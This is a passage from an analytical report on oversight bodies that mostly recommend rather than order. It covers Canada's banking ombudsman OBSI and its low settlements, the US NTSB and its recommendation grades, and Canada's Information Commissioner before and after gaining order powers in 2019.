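The survey evidence looks like an attempt to supply the cogent reasons that *Bradley* requires. So far, the women's lawsuit has produced only a better-argued refusal. Only another court case could establish whether the argument is good enough, and the campaigners said in January that they were taking legal advice.

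The Ombudsman's other route is through Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Women's State Pension Age Communication* (2026), a transcript of the minister's statement to the House of Commons, lists 22 speakers. Two weeks later, the Ombudsman wrote about the decision to the Commons committee that examines her office's work (Sussex, 2026, *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*). MPs can embarrass a minister this way, which is often enough when the remedy is cheap. When it costs billions, they would have to outvote the government, and the minister's own party usually holds most of the votes.

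### When a private firm has to be persuaded

OBSI is a non-profit body that settles disputes between consumers and about 1,500 Canadian banks and investment firms, which fund it. If its investigators find that a firm treated a customer unfairly, they can recommend compensation of up to 350,000 Canadian dollars. The firm does not have to pay. If it refuses and the two sides do not settle, OBSI publishes a report naming it.

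Independent reviewers evaluate OBSI every five years and have complained about this arrangement for about 15 years. In 2016 Deborah Battell, a former banking ombudsman in New Zealand, reported that in 2015 about 18 per cent of consumers had received less than OBSI recommended, and six investment firms had refused to pay the recommended amount. OBSI had named 18 firms since 2011. According to the trade news site Insurance Portal, Battell thought that naming firms was counterproductive, both for resolving disputes and for public confidence.

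Later figures show better compliance. In fiscal years 2018 to 2021, 39 of the 674 investment cases that ended in compensation, or about 6 per cent, settled for less than OBSI had recommended, according to Insurance Portal's *Joint regulators publish 2021 annual report*. The number of these low settlements since fiscal 2018 had reached 50 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *OBSI Joint Regulators Committee Annual Report for 2025* (2026), so they fell from almost ten a year to about three. No firm refused outright in 2025, and OBSI has not published a report on a refusal since December 2020.

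OBSI gained no power over firms in these years, so the improvement counts in favor of persuasion. Regulators may also have contributed, because they have been watching low settlements closely and considering whether to make OBSI's decisions binding. Firms that don't want binding decisions have a reason to avoid low settlements while the regulators decide.

The remaining low settlements are few but expensive for the investors who accept them. On average, these investors received about 60 per cent of what OBSI had recommended. The average shortfall was $8,903 where the recommendation was $50,000 or less, and $65,502 where it was higher. The larger cases account for about nine tenths of the total shortfall of $2.1 million. Twenty-eight firms were involved, and 12 of them settled below the recommendation more than once. When regulators followed up, two firms paid more in three of the 50 cases.

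Banks are easier to persuade than investment firms. They told Poonam Puri, a law professor who reviewed OBSI with Dina Milivojevic, that they would never risk the publication of a refusal, and the refusals appear to have come entirely from investment firms, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper. In the model of compliance set out earlier, R, the loss that follows exposure, is high for a bank with millions of customers but may be low for a small investment dealer that few people have heard of. Low public awareness of OBSI also limits how much damage its reports can do. Its own surveys suggest that only 10 to 15 per cent of the public has heard of it, according to the latest review, the Australian consultancy crkhoury's *Independent Evaluation of Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI)* (2026).

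But banks also settle low. In 2025, low settlements left five bank customers a total of $26,544 short and four investors a total of $175,714 short.

### Why investors accept less

A low settlement begins with a proposal that OBSI sends to the firm but not to the customer. In it, the investigator explains what the firm did wrong and what it should pay. The firm can agree, argue or offer less. If it offers less, OBSI passes the offer on to the customer and warns that OBSI cannot make the firm pay. Investigators only sometimes tell the customer what they think a fair sum would be, so the customer may be bargaining without knowing the figure OBSI recommended to the firm. The consultancy recommended that OBSI send the proposal to both.

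Suppose OBSI recommends that a firm pay an investor $100,000. The investor thinks she has an even chance of winning that amount in court, and would spend $30,000 on lawyers whether she won or lost. Suing is therefore worth $20,000 to her on average. Suppose also that refusing would cost the firm $70,000 in bad publicity and legal risk. Any settlement between $20,000 and $70,000 would then leave both sides better off than a refusal.

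The firm may succeed with a low offer even if a refusal would cost it $150,000, because the investor doesn't know about that cost and may take $60,000 for fear of getting nothing. If she accepts, OBSI does not publish a report naming the firm. The threat to refuse can therefore lower settlements even in a year when no firm refuses, so the absence of refusals in 2025 is less reassuring than it looks.

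*Independent Evaluation of the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI)* (Puri and Milivojevic, 2022) makes the same point, that naming and shaming gives both parties an economic incentive to settle below the recommendation. The reviewers saw this in the files of six recent low-settlement cases. They thought OBSI's reasoning was sound in all six, but its lack of power affected the negotiation in most of them. Some firms appeared to drag out the investigation as a tactic, some customers grew impatient or afraid of ending up with nothing, and one customer pleaded for a reasonable settlement. The cases show how the bargaining works, but six are too few to establish how common these problems are.

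If OBSI's decisions were binding, the investor in the example could wait for an award of $100,000. She would have little reason to accept much less, except to get the money sooner.

### Britain's binding scheme and Canada's plan for one

The UK Financial Ombudsman Service handles the same sort of complaint as OBSI and can compel payment. One of its investigators gives a preliminary view, and if either side rejects it, an ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it, and a consumer who rejects it can still go to court. Its award limit is also higher than OBSI's, at about 847,500 Canadian dollars.

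Reviewers recommended binding powers for OBSI in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and the consultancy did so again in July 2026. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Canadian securities regulators propose binding regime for investment-related disputes* describes the plan for a binding regime that the securities regulators published in November 2023 and revised in July 2025. The plan covers investments but not banking, and the consultancy saw no good reason for the difference.

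Under the plan, OBSI would first investigate and make a recommendation, as it does now. The recommendation would become binding if the firm did not object in time and the customer did not reject it. Either side could ask for a second stage, in which OBSI would review the case and issue a decision. The decision would bind both sides if the customer had asked for the review; otherwise, the customer could still reject it. If a firm did not comply with a final decision, it could be filed as a court order, according to the legal news site Mondaq. For complaints over $75,000, OBSI would have to bring in outside decision makers for the second stage.

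The final rules had still not appeared in July 2026. Each province and territory must also pass its own legislation, and *Accountability Matters*, from the investor advocacy group FAIR Canada, lists New Brunswick and Saskatchewan among the few provinces that have. An opinion article in Investment Executive called the plan a necessary step but "over-engineered" by compromises with reluctant governments and industry.

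### Would binding decisions turn ombudsmen into courts?

Holly Nicholson, who ran Canada's ombudsman service for life and health insurance, argued against binding decisions in 2016. An ombudsman is supposed to be fair, fast and effective. If an ombudsman can force someone to pay, that person must have due process, which in her view means an appeal, and appeals take time. A customer who wins the appeal still has to collect the money. Her own service could only recommend, and she said insurers had accepted all of its final recommendations.

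Canada's plan gives her view some support. It would add a second stage, outside decision makers and closer supervision by regulators, none of which OBSI needs while it can only make recommendations. The 2023 version allowed limited exchange of evidence and even cross-examination of the customer where a dispute required it, according to Mondaq's *The CSA has proposed making OBSI decisions binding*. Recommendations above $50,000 account for most of the low settlements, so many of the investors who stand to gain most from binding decisions would also face the most court-like procedure.

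But the plan does not include the appeal that Nicholson thought unavoidable. A firm could ask a judge to review whether OBSI had acted lawfully, but not to decide the dispute again. Investment Executive reported that investor advocates oppose an appeal because firms have more lawyers and more time. Collecting the money might be easier than Nicholson feared, since investment firms need a licence. Neil Gross, then head of FAIR Canada, argued that firms would have to pay in full to keep theirs.

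The consultancy's comparison of ombudsman schemes does not suggest that binding decisions make a scheme expensive. The cost figures are in Canadian dollars, and the consultancy adjusted the British and Australian ones to account for complaints that take very little work.

| Scheme | Can it bind firms? | Complaints a year | Cost per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSI (Canada) | No | 6,500 | $3,385 |
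| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Yes | 305,000 | $2,013 |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Yes | 104,000 | $3,671 |
| Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman (Ireland) | Yes | 7,000 | $3,428 |

The British service costs much less per complaint than OBSI, but it is also nearly fifty times the size and more automated. Ireland's scheme is a better comparison because it is about as big as OBSI, and its cost per complaint is almost the same. The consultancy warns that differences between countries can make these ratios quite misleading, so the table is more useful for ruling out a large added cost from binding powers than for measuring a small one.

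The evidence on speed is mixed. OBSI closed its investment investigations in 63 days on average in 2025, and the consultancy thought its times compared well with those of schemes abroad. This supports Nicholson's argument, although OBSI starts counting only when an investigator takes the case and excludes days lost waiting for late information from firms. Firms delayed 24 per cent of investment cases, by an average of 34 days. The reviewers also found that when OBSI thinks a customer deserves compensation, its investigators often spend longer going back and forth with the firm than investigators at other schemes do, because the others can pass the dispute to someone with the power to decide it. Binding powers would therefore probably speed up some cases in which a firm owes money, but slow down those in which the firm uses every available stage.

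The British pension disputes also give reason to doubt that non-binding recommendations keep the process quick and informal. All three ended up in court. In the state pension case, the investigation took almost six years to produce a final report, and the government's second refusal came nearly two years after that.

This does not mean that the PHSO should be able to bind ministers. A financial firm that loses a case compensates its own customer for its own mistake, up to a limit. In the state pension case, a binding award could have let an unelected official commit billions of pounds of taxpayers' money. Ministers can at least claim to be weighing compensation for the women born in the 1950s against other uses of public money, and voters can punish them for choosing badly. An investment firm cannot defend itself in this way when it offers a customer 60 per cent of what it owes her.

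## The US transport accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and the more serious accidents on railroads, roads, ships and pipelines. Like an ombudsman, it acts after the harm has occurred. Its staff can enter a crash site and make witnesses testify, but the board can only recommend a remedy.

Congress set up the board in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1974. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board's safety recommendations are not binding. It makes binding decisions only when it hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines against penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying.

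### From wreckage to recommendation

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries.

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, the board's investigators may enter the property where an accident happened, "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation" and inspect any related record. The general authority section of the Code's *Administrative* provisions lets the board hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence.

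The board has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board can make a manufacturer or an operator a "party" to the investigation if it has useful technical knowledge. The engineers who designed an aircraft may therefore help work out why it crashed. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the others. According to the regulations on FindLaw, a company may not send a lawyer, or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers, and it can lose its party status if it does.

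Parties can propose findings, but the board decides the probable cause, its formal judgment of why the accident happened. In June 2025 it concluded that four bolts meant to hold the Alaska Airlines panel were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. It attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. It made 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA and repeated five older ones.

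### Ninety days to answer

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Transportation Secretary to send the board a formal written response to each recommendation within 90 days. The response must state whether the Secretary will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a proposed timetable for any adoption and detailed reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the responses in a free online database. The agencies that answer the Office of Advocacy have a similar duty, but they can wait to respond until they publish the final rule.

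This law does not require companies to reply to the NTSB's recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent.

The board then grades the reply. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen grades, of which four matter most:

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable | The recipient plans to do what the board asked, or something as good |
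| Open, unacceptable | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board is still pressing |
| Closed, acceptable | The recipient reports that it has finished the work |
| Closed, unacceptable | The recipient has refused or run out of time, and the board has stopped pressing |

If a recipient convinces the board that a recommendation would not work, the board closes it as "reconsidered", which counts neither for nor against the recipient.

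A recipient cannot earn a good grade just by claiming to have complied. In 2012 the board asked the Coast Guard to bring its post-accident drug and alcohol testing of civilian staff into line with a federal regulation. The Coast Guard replied that its new policies met the intent of the request and asked the board to close it. The board read the policies and found that they allowed drug tests but not alcohol tests for the civilians who direct ship traffic. It could not get the Coast Guard to fix this, and in 2025, 13 years after the request, it closed the recommendation and graded the response unacceptable.

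### What the success rate counts

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives a long-run success rate of 82 per cent, from more than 13,000 closed recommendations. Unlike an acceptance rate, it counts a recommendation as a success only if the recipient has carried it out. But it leaves out every recommendation still open, and the board decides when to close them.

The table gives figures for 2025, and its last column shows how many recommendations were still open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year.

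| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Share acceptable | Open, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Other Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 27 | 1 | 96% | 137 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | not reported |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% | not reported |

The FAA looks like the worst recipient by far, but this is partly because the board gave up on six recommendations to it that year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had five acceptable closures and no unacceptable ones, but it also had 62 recommendations open with unacceptable responses. If the board had closed all of those in 2025, the agency's score would have dropped from 100 per cent to 7. That would be unfair to the agency, since it sets one year's successes against many years of disagreements, but it shows how much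 the score depends on how long the board keeps disputed recommendations open.

The board's own counts also differ. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures for 2025, so the acceptable share is still close to 90 per cent.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis with journalists at Indiana University, gives a longer record for the FAA. Over 25 years, the board either closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. The FAA had not refused all of the replaced recommendations, so its refusal rate is probably lower.

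The "other recipients" include states, unions and trade associations as well as companies, so the data do not give a rate for companies alone. The group still did well even though the Secretary's duty to respond does not cover it, so that duty is unlikely to be the main reason recipients comply.

How hard a recommendation is to carry out probably matters more. In 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, after a part that controls its pitch came apart because a small locking ring was missing. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or take apart the mechanism. In April 2026 the board closed its recommendation for this change, and two related ones, as acceptable. Rewriting a manual costs little, and the board had also written to the American and Canadian regulators, who could have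 ordered changes if the company had done nothing. A recommendation to a regulator, by contrast, often requires it to write a rule for a whole industry and defend it against the companies that will pay for the changes.

The success rate also excludes changes made before the board issues any recommendation. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle hit the bumping post at the end of a line in Norristown, Pennsylvania. While working with the board's investigators, the transit agency cut the speed limit for trains approaching end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The board counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, though its definition also includes changes that did not result from an investigation.

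### Positive train control

Positive train control stops a train when the engineer fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, compares them with the signals and speed limits ahead, and applies the brakes if necessary.

The board began asking for protection of this kind in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, and killed four people. In 1990 it put the idea on its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements. The Federal Railroad Administration could have required the system but did not. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train engineer who was exchanging text messages ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. By mid-October the president had signed a law requiring positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

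The law set a deadline of the end of 2015, but the railroads were not ready and Congress extended it. The railroads finished installing the system in December 2020. Before then, two derailments that the system would have prevented killed eight people in Philadelphia in 2015 and three near DuPont, Washington, in 2017.

The board has counted about 150 accidents since 1969 that positive train control could have prevented. More than 300 people died in them. Some of these deaths clearly resulted from the delay, since the technology was available well before 2008. Not all of them did, because the digital radio and satellite positioning that many railroads use for the system did not exist in 1970.

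Cost was the main obstacle. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. On that estimate, the regulator had a serious reason to refuse, and a board with the power to issue orders would have faced the same objection. The case is therefore weaker evidence against persuasion than it first appears. The agency with enforcement powers did not want to use them, and Congress overruled it only after 25 people died in one afternoon.

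The board got a much faster response after the collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner crashed into the Potomac River, killing 67 people. Investigators found that one helicopter route ran too close to the path of airplanes using one of the runways. On 7 March, less than six weeks after the collision, the board made two urgent recommendations to the FAA about the route. The Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. He could keep helicopters out of a short stretch of airspace at little expense, without a vote in Congress or new equipment on thousands of aircraft.

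The response to the rest of that investigation has been slower. The board finished the investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations, and six months later it complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. The Senate and the House had each passed a bill in response but had not agreed on a final text before their August recess, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

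These recommendations all followed one accident that had the whole country's attention, so attention alone cannot explain why two succeeded at once and others stalled. The cost of a change and the number of people who have to agree to it seem to matter at least as much. Public attention after Chatsworth led to a law within weeks, but it did not get the railroads to build the system any faster.

### Should investigators also enforce?

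The usual argument for separating investigation from enforcement is that people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. A mechanic who forgot a bolt has good reason to keep quiet if the person asking can take away his licence. Companies also worry about lawsuits, so federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports in suits for damages. The same concern comes up in AI incident reporting. Braithwaite's fieldwork gives the argument some support, since the inspectors he studied learned more when they came as advisers.

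In 1974 Congress also reasoned that an accident investigator could do its job properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The Transportation Department writes safety rules and runs parts of the transport system, so an honest investigation will sometimes conclude that the department caused an accident. The Alaska Airlines report, which faulted the FAA as well as Boeing, is the kind of result Congress wanted. If the board wrote rules itself, it would eventually have to investigate an accident that one of its own rules had failed to prevent.

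Separation also lets the board ask for more. It does not have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost, so it could keep asking for positive train control for 38 years while the regulator's economists rejected it. A board that could issue orders would have to defend them in court, and might well issue only those it expected the court to uphold.

The candor argument is weaker than it seems because the FAA takes part in the board's aviation investigations, so an airline that speaks frankly may be doing so in front of the agency that can punish it. A manufacturer's engineers also know how a finding could hurt their employer, even if its lawyers cannot take part. Congress gave the board subpoena power, which suggests that lawmakers never expected voluntary cooperation to be enough.

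The stronger objection is that the board can do nothing more when a regulator refuses a recommendation. In 2019 it asked the FAA to bring all air tours in powered airplanes and helicopters under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that its existing approach and a new rule on safety management were enough. The board disagreed and wrote in 2025 that it remained worried about passengers on these flights, but it closed the recommendation because the FAA did not intend to do anything more.

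Giving the board power over the FAA would solve this problem, but the board would lose much of the independence that makes its reports credible. A smaller change would be to let someone review the reasons for a refusal, as British judges can under *Bradley* when a minister rejects an ombudsman's finding. The Transportation Secretary already has to give those reasons in writing, and the board publishes them, but the board cannot ask a judge to decide whether they are sound.

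### Removals and empty seats

The independence Congress wanted for the board also depends on who can dismiss its members. In May 2025 the Trump administration fired the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat appointed by President Biden. Experts could not remember a similar firing at the board, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later cited his performance, and Brown went to court.

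In March 2026 the White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board's public face after the Reagan National collision. It said it had received reports that he drank on the job, harassed staff and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied this and called the firing a "political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026).

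In February the Senate had confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines safety executive, to replace Brown, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. The board therefore had four members after Inman's removal. In August the new vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the board would fall to three members, the minimum for a quorum, unless somebody filled a seat before 2 October.

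There is no public evidence that either removal changed a finding. But members who can lose their jobs without warning may be slower to blame an agency that the president controls, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is in a worse position than the transport accident board. It reviews safety at the sites where the Department of Energy and its contractors make and maintain nuclear weapons. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains that the DNFSB has no regulatory authority and that the department does not have to follow its recommendations. But the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each one, and the department must report to Congress every year on how it is carrying out those it accepted (Department of Energy, 2026).

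The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, when its chair retired (DNFSB, 2025). Another member's term ended in October, leaving only Patricia Lee (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). Members used to be able to stay on until a successor arrived, but Congress has restricted this since fiscal year 2020 (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

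The board kept working. In October it sent the department a report on a plutonium facility at Los Alamos, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) described its safety reviews as continuing in December, with Lee still its only member. But The Spokesman-Review reported that GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice". The board's formal recommendations had never been binding either, but the Energy Secretary has to answer them in public, whereas the Secretary can ignore advice.

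## Canada's Information Commissioner before and after order powers

People in Canada can ask the federal government for its records under the Access to Information Act, which came into force in 1983. The Act covers more than 250 institutions, from large departments to the national broadcaster, and normally gives them 30 days to answer. If the answer is late or incomplete, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who is independent of the government and reports to Parliament.

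Until Bill C-58 became law in June 2019, the Commissioner could only recommend that an institution release records. The bill let her issue binding orders as well. Few offices have worked under both designs, so comparing this one before and after the change can help show what order powers add, although several other things changed at about the same time.

### The complaint process under each system

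Under the old system, a Commissioner who upheld a complaint sent the institution a formal recommendation. If the institution still refused to release the records, she could ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, but only with the complainant's consent, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Court proceedings*. The complainant could also go to court, but until one of them did, the institution could keep withholding the records.

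A lawsuit could get records released without a judgment. The Federal Court case *Canada (Information Commissioner) v. Canada (National Defence)* (2014) concerned the Department of National Defence's late answer to a request for records. The department handed over the records shortly before the hearing, then asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

Bill C-58 moved the burden of going to court to the institution, at least on paper. The Commissioner now tells the institution what she intends to order and asks whether it will comply. She then issues the order, which can require the institution to release records or to answer a request by a set date. The institution must obey unless it asks the Federal Court for a review, which it has 30 business days to do, according to a speech in Parliament on openparliament.ca.

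### What changed after 2019, and what did not

The table combines figures from the Office of the Information Commissioner's 2018–19 annual report, *Statistics* (2026) and *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026). Fiscal years start in April.

| Fiscal year | New complaints | Complaints closed by investigation | Orders | Orders as a share of those closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 2,467 | 2,608 | no power | – |
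| 2019–20 | – | 5,528 | 0 | 0% |
| 2020–21 | 4,068 | 4,060 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2021–22 | 6,945 | 6,787 | 27 | 0.4% |
| 2022–23 | 7,407 | 8,089 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 2023–24 | 3,361 | 4,183 | 310 | 7.4% |
| 2024–25 | 3,626 | 4,108 | 375 | 9.1% |
| 2025–26 | 3,900 | 3,955 | 340 | 8.6% |

The office closed more than twice as many complaints in 2019–20 as in the year before without issuing any orders, so orders cannot explain this early increase. The Commissioner could make orders only on complaints registered on or after 21 June 2019, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Annual report 2019–20*. Closures had already risen by 76 per cent in 2018–19, and the median time to close a complaint had fallen. Caroline Maynard, who became Commissioner in 2018, had made the backlog her priority and brought in temporary investigators, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's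 *2018-2019 Departmental Results Report*.

Later years are hard to compare for other reasons. Institutions received about 146,000 requests in 2020–21, the first full year of the pandemic, and 223,000 the next year. The immigration department receives more than 80 per cent of all requests, so problems there can shift the national totals. In 2023–24 the office began to count inadmissible complaints separately, which may account for part of that year's sharp fall in complaints. Bill C-58 also abolished every fee except a $5 application charge and let institutions ask the Commissioner for permission to ignore abusive requests.

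Outcomes for complainants are a better comparison. In 2018–19, two thirds of the investigations the office finished brought the complainant more information or a faster answer. In 2025–26, Maynard stopped 1,930 investigations early, mostly because the institution had answered the requester, and upheld another 662 complaints. Together these were 66 per cent of the investigations closed that year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they provide no evidence that the power to order made complainants more likely to benefit.

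Settlement rates appear similar before and after the office gained order powers. In 2015, when the office could only recommend, a pilot project run by a previous Commissioner, Suzanne Legault, settled 70 per cent of cases by mediation. The Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 Review of the Access to Information Act* (2026), Maynard's submission to a government review of the Act, gives about the same figure for complaints resolved before the end of an investigation in 2025–26. That figure appears to include 825 complaints that complainants dropped, and some of those complainants may have simply given up.

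The power to issue orders did change how stubborn cases end. In one case, the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, refused to release senior officials' signatures on internal documents because it considered them personal information. Maynard and the Privacy Commissioner both disagreed. After Maynard ordered disclosure, the department kept its view but got the officials' consent and released the signatures. If she could only have recommended disclosure, releasing them would have required the department to change its mind or somebody to sue.

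Of the 340 orders in 2025–26, 288 dealt with lateness and directed the institution to answer the request, which the Act already required.

Maynard told a House of Commons committee in 2026 that the power to issue orders had a "significant positive impact" on the whole system. But she wrote in the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Letter to the President of the Treasury Board (January 2026)* (2026) that the system had "steadily deteriorated" since 2018. Both statements could be true, because orders cover so few requests. Institutions missed the legal deadline for more than 20 per cent of requests in 2024–25, or over 40,000. The Commissioner issued 329 orders about lateness that year, roughly one for every 120 late answers. A department that is behind can reasonably expect no order about most of its late requests, and it pays no fine if it receives one.

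Library and Archives Canada, which holds old government records, is the best example of an institution that improved. The number of orders against it fell from 109 in 2023–24 to 16 in 2025–26. The orders may have contributed to the improvement, but Maynard gives much of the credit to an action plan that followed her 2022 investigation of its delays, and that she had recommended rather than ordered.

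### Going to court to gain time

Institutions asked the Federal Court to review 22 orders in 2025–26. Four of these cases concerned what information the public may see. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, for instance, argues that it should not have to disclose how many people pay for its streaming service because the number is commercially sensitive, and a court is a sensible place to settle that dispute.

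In the other 18 cases, the institution disputed how soon it had to answer. Such cases seldom reach a judge. Of 16 similar cases left over from the year before, institutions dropped 15 after answering the request, and only one went to a hearing. Institutions dropped another 16 of the timing cases in 2025–26 for the same reason, nearly all within six months of filing.

An institution can challenge an order, keep working on the request while the case is pending, and withdraw before anyone rules on whether the order was right. The minister responsible for Library and Archives Canada brought 16 of the 18 new timing cases, and the archives received 16 orders that year. Some of the cases may concern orders from the previous year, but it looks as though the archives now challenges nearly every order it receives. That makes the fall in the number of orders against it a little less impressive.

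Orders still helped the people waiting for answers. Most of the new timing cases arose because an institution had given itself an unreasonably long extension. In 69 per cent of those cases, the institution answered between two months and two years before the extension was due to end.

### When an institution ignores an order

Some institutions neither obey an order nor challenge it. On 15 June 2022, National Defence received a request for records on the military's COVID-19 vaccination mandate and other health measures. The department extended its deadline by 90 days and missed the new one, and the requester complained in October. In June 2023, Maynard told the department that she planned to order a complete answer by 30 November, and it replied that it would comply. She made the order in July. The department did not ask for a review, and it did not give a complete answer by the November deadline.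 The Office of the Information Commissioner's *Notice of Application* (2023), which she filed in court that December, describes these events.

The Commissioner asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to carry out a legal duty. She said in her filing that she had exhausted her authority under the Act and had no other adequate remedy. In January 2025, more than two and a half years after the original request, the court dismissed the application as moot without a hearing and awarded her $4,500 in costs, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Information Commissioner of Canada v. Minister of National Defence*. The same department had used the same argument a decade earlier, when the Commissioner could only make recommendations.

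The office publishes whether each institution has given notice that it will carry out an order. National Defence had given that notice, so this case would have counted as a success in an acceptance rate.

Maynard had applied for mandamus nine times by June 2026. Six applications were against National Defence, and the other three were against the state-owned pipeline company Trans Mountain, the Immigration and Refugee Board and Health Canada. All nine ended before a hearing, after the institution had complied. Health Canada complied about four months after she applied.

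Nine cases out of some 1,200 orders is less than one per cent, so open defiance is rare. But the count covers only cases in which the Commissioner went to court, and leaves out institutions that complied a few weeks late. In ten investigations in 2025–26, the Privy Council Office did not tell her whether it would carry out her orders, although the Act requires it to.

When an MP asked Maynard in 2024 why National Defence had not complied, she said the department was often short of resources, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #113 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. If so, the department resembles the firm in the earlier compliance model that lacked the engineers to comply. The explanation is less convincing for an institution that promised to meet a date more than four months away and could have disputed it.

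### The missing step

The Commissioner's orders are legally binding, although the advocacy group World Press Freedom Canada has claimed they are not. However, she has no direct way to enforce them. If an institution ignores an order, she has to start a new lawsuit and show that the institution has a duty to obey, that it has had reasonable time to comply, and that nothing else will work.

The usual remedy is certification. The Commissioner would register her order with the Federal Court, giving it the same force as a judge's order. Anyone who disobeyed it would then risk punishment for contempt of court, so the institution could no longer wait for a lawsuit and comply just before the hearing.

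Parliament had been warned. Legault had asked for "a true order-making model" with certification, according to openparliament.ca, and Maynard raised the same issue while Bill C-58 was still before Parliament. In the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Letter to the President of the Treasury Board (March 2025)* (2025), Maynard recalled being told that such changes were unnecessary. She complained that some institutions were "in effect ignoring" her orders and that the lawsuits wasted money on both sides, both of which the government pays for.

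In March 2026 the government proposed adding certification, along with "standardized requirements" for making orders. The proposal appears in the *2025 review of the Access to Information Act*, a consultation paper from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that administers the Act. The paper also suggests that the Commissioner put more weight on mediation. Institutions had complained that the number of orders was becoming hard to manage, and that each order forced them to put one requester ahead of others who had also been waiting.

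That complaint deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if a department has a fixed number of staff, an order may speed up one answer by delaying another. The Commissioner's figures would record only the faster answer. Maynard replies that a shortage of staff should not limit a legal right. She opposes a related proposal to let institutions consider their own capacity when they set extensions, because it could excuse them for understaffing the offices that answer requests. She is probably right about the incentive, but neither an order nor certification would add staff.

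### What the provinces do

The Secretariat lists six provinces and territories where a commissioner's order can already become enforceable as a court order: Alberta, British Columbia, Newfoundland and Labrador, the Northwest Territories, Prince Edward Island and Quebec. Ontario is not listed, although its commissioner has long been able to make orders.

British Columbia and Ontario try mediation first, and an adjudicator decides only the disputes that remain. Quebec's commission works more like a tribunal and holds hearings. The federal office also tries to settle complaints, but does so during the same investigation that may end in an order. An institution may speak more freely to a mediator who will not decide the case. Maynard argues that a separate mediation power would change little, since she issues orders only after attempts to settle have failed, and more talks would add delay.

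Newfoundland and Labrador gets much the same result in a different way. Its commissioner recommends that a public body release records, and a body that rejects the recommendation must ask a court to declare that it need not comply. If the body neither complies nor goes to court, the commissioner can file the recommendation as a court order. That power is presumably why the province appears on the Secretariat's list.

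Under this rule, National Defence would have gained nothing by staying silent. The requester would not have needed a lawyer, and the Commissioner would not have needed mandamus. The rule also partly answers Holly Nicholson's objection that binding decisions push an informal office, such as a financial ombudsman, into court-like procedure. The commissioner's process can stay informal because a judge hears the disputes that a public body chooses to contest.

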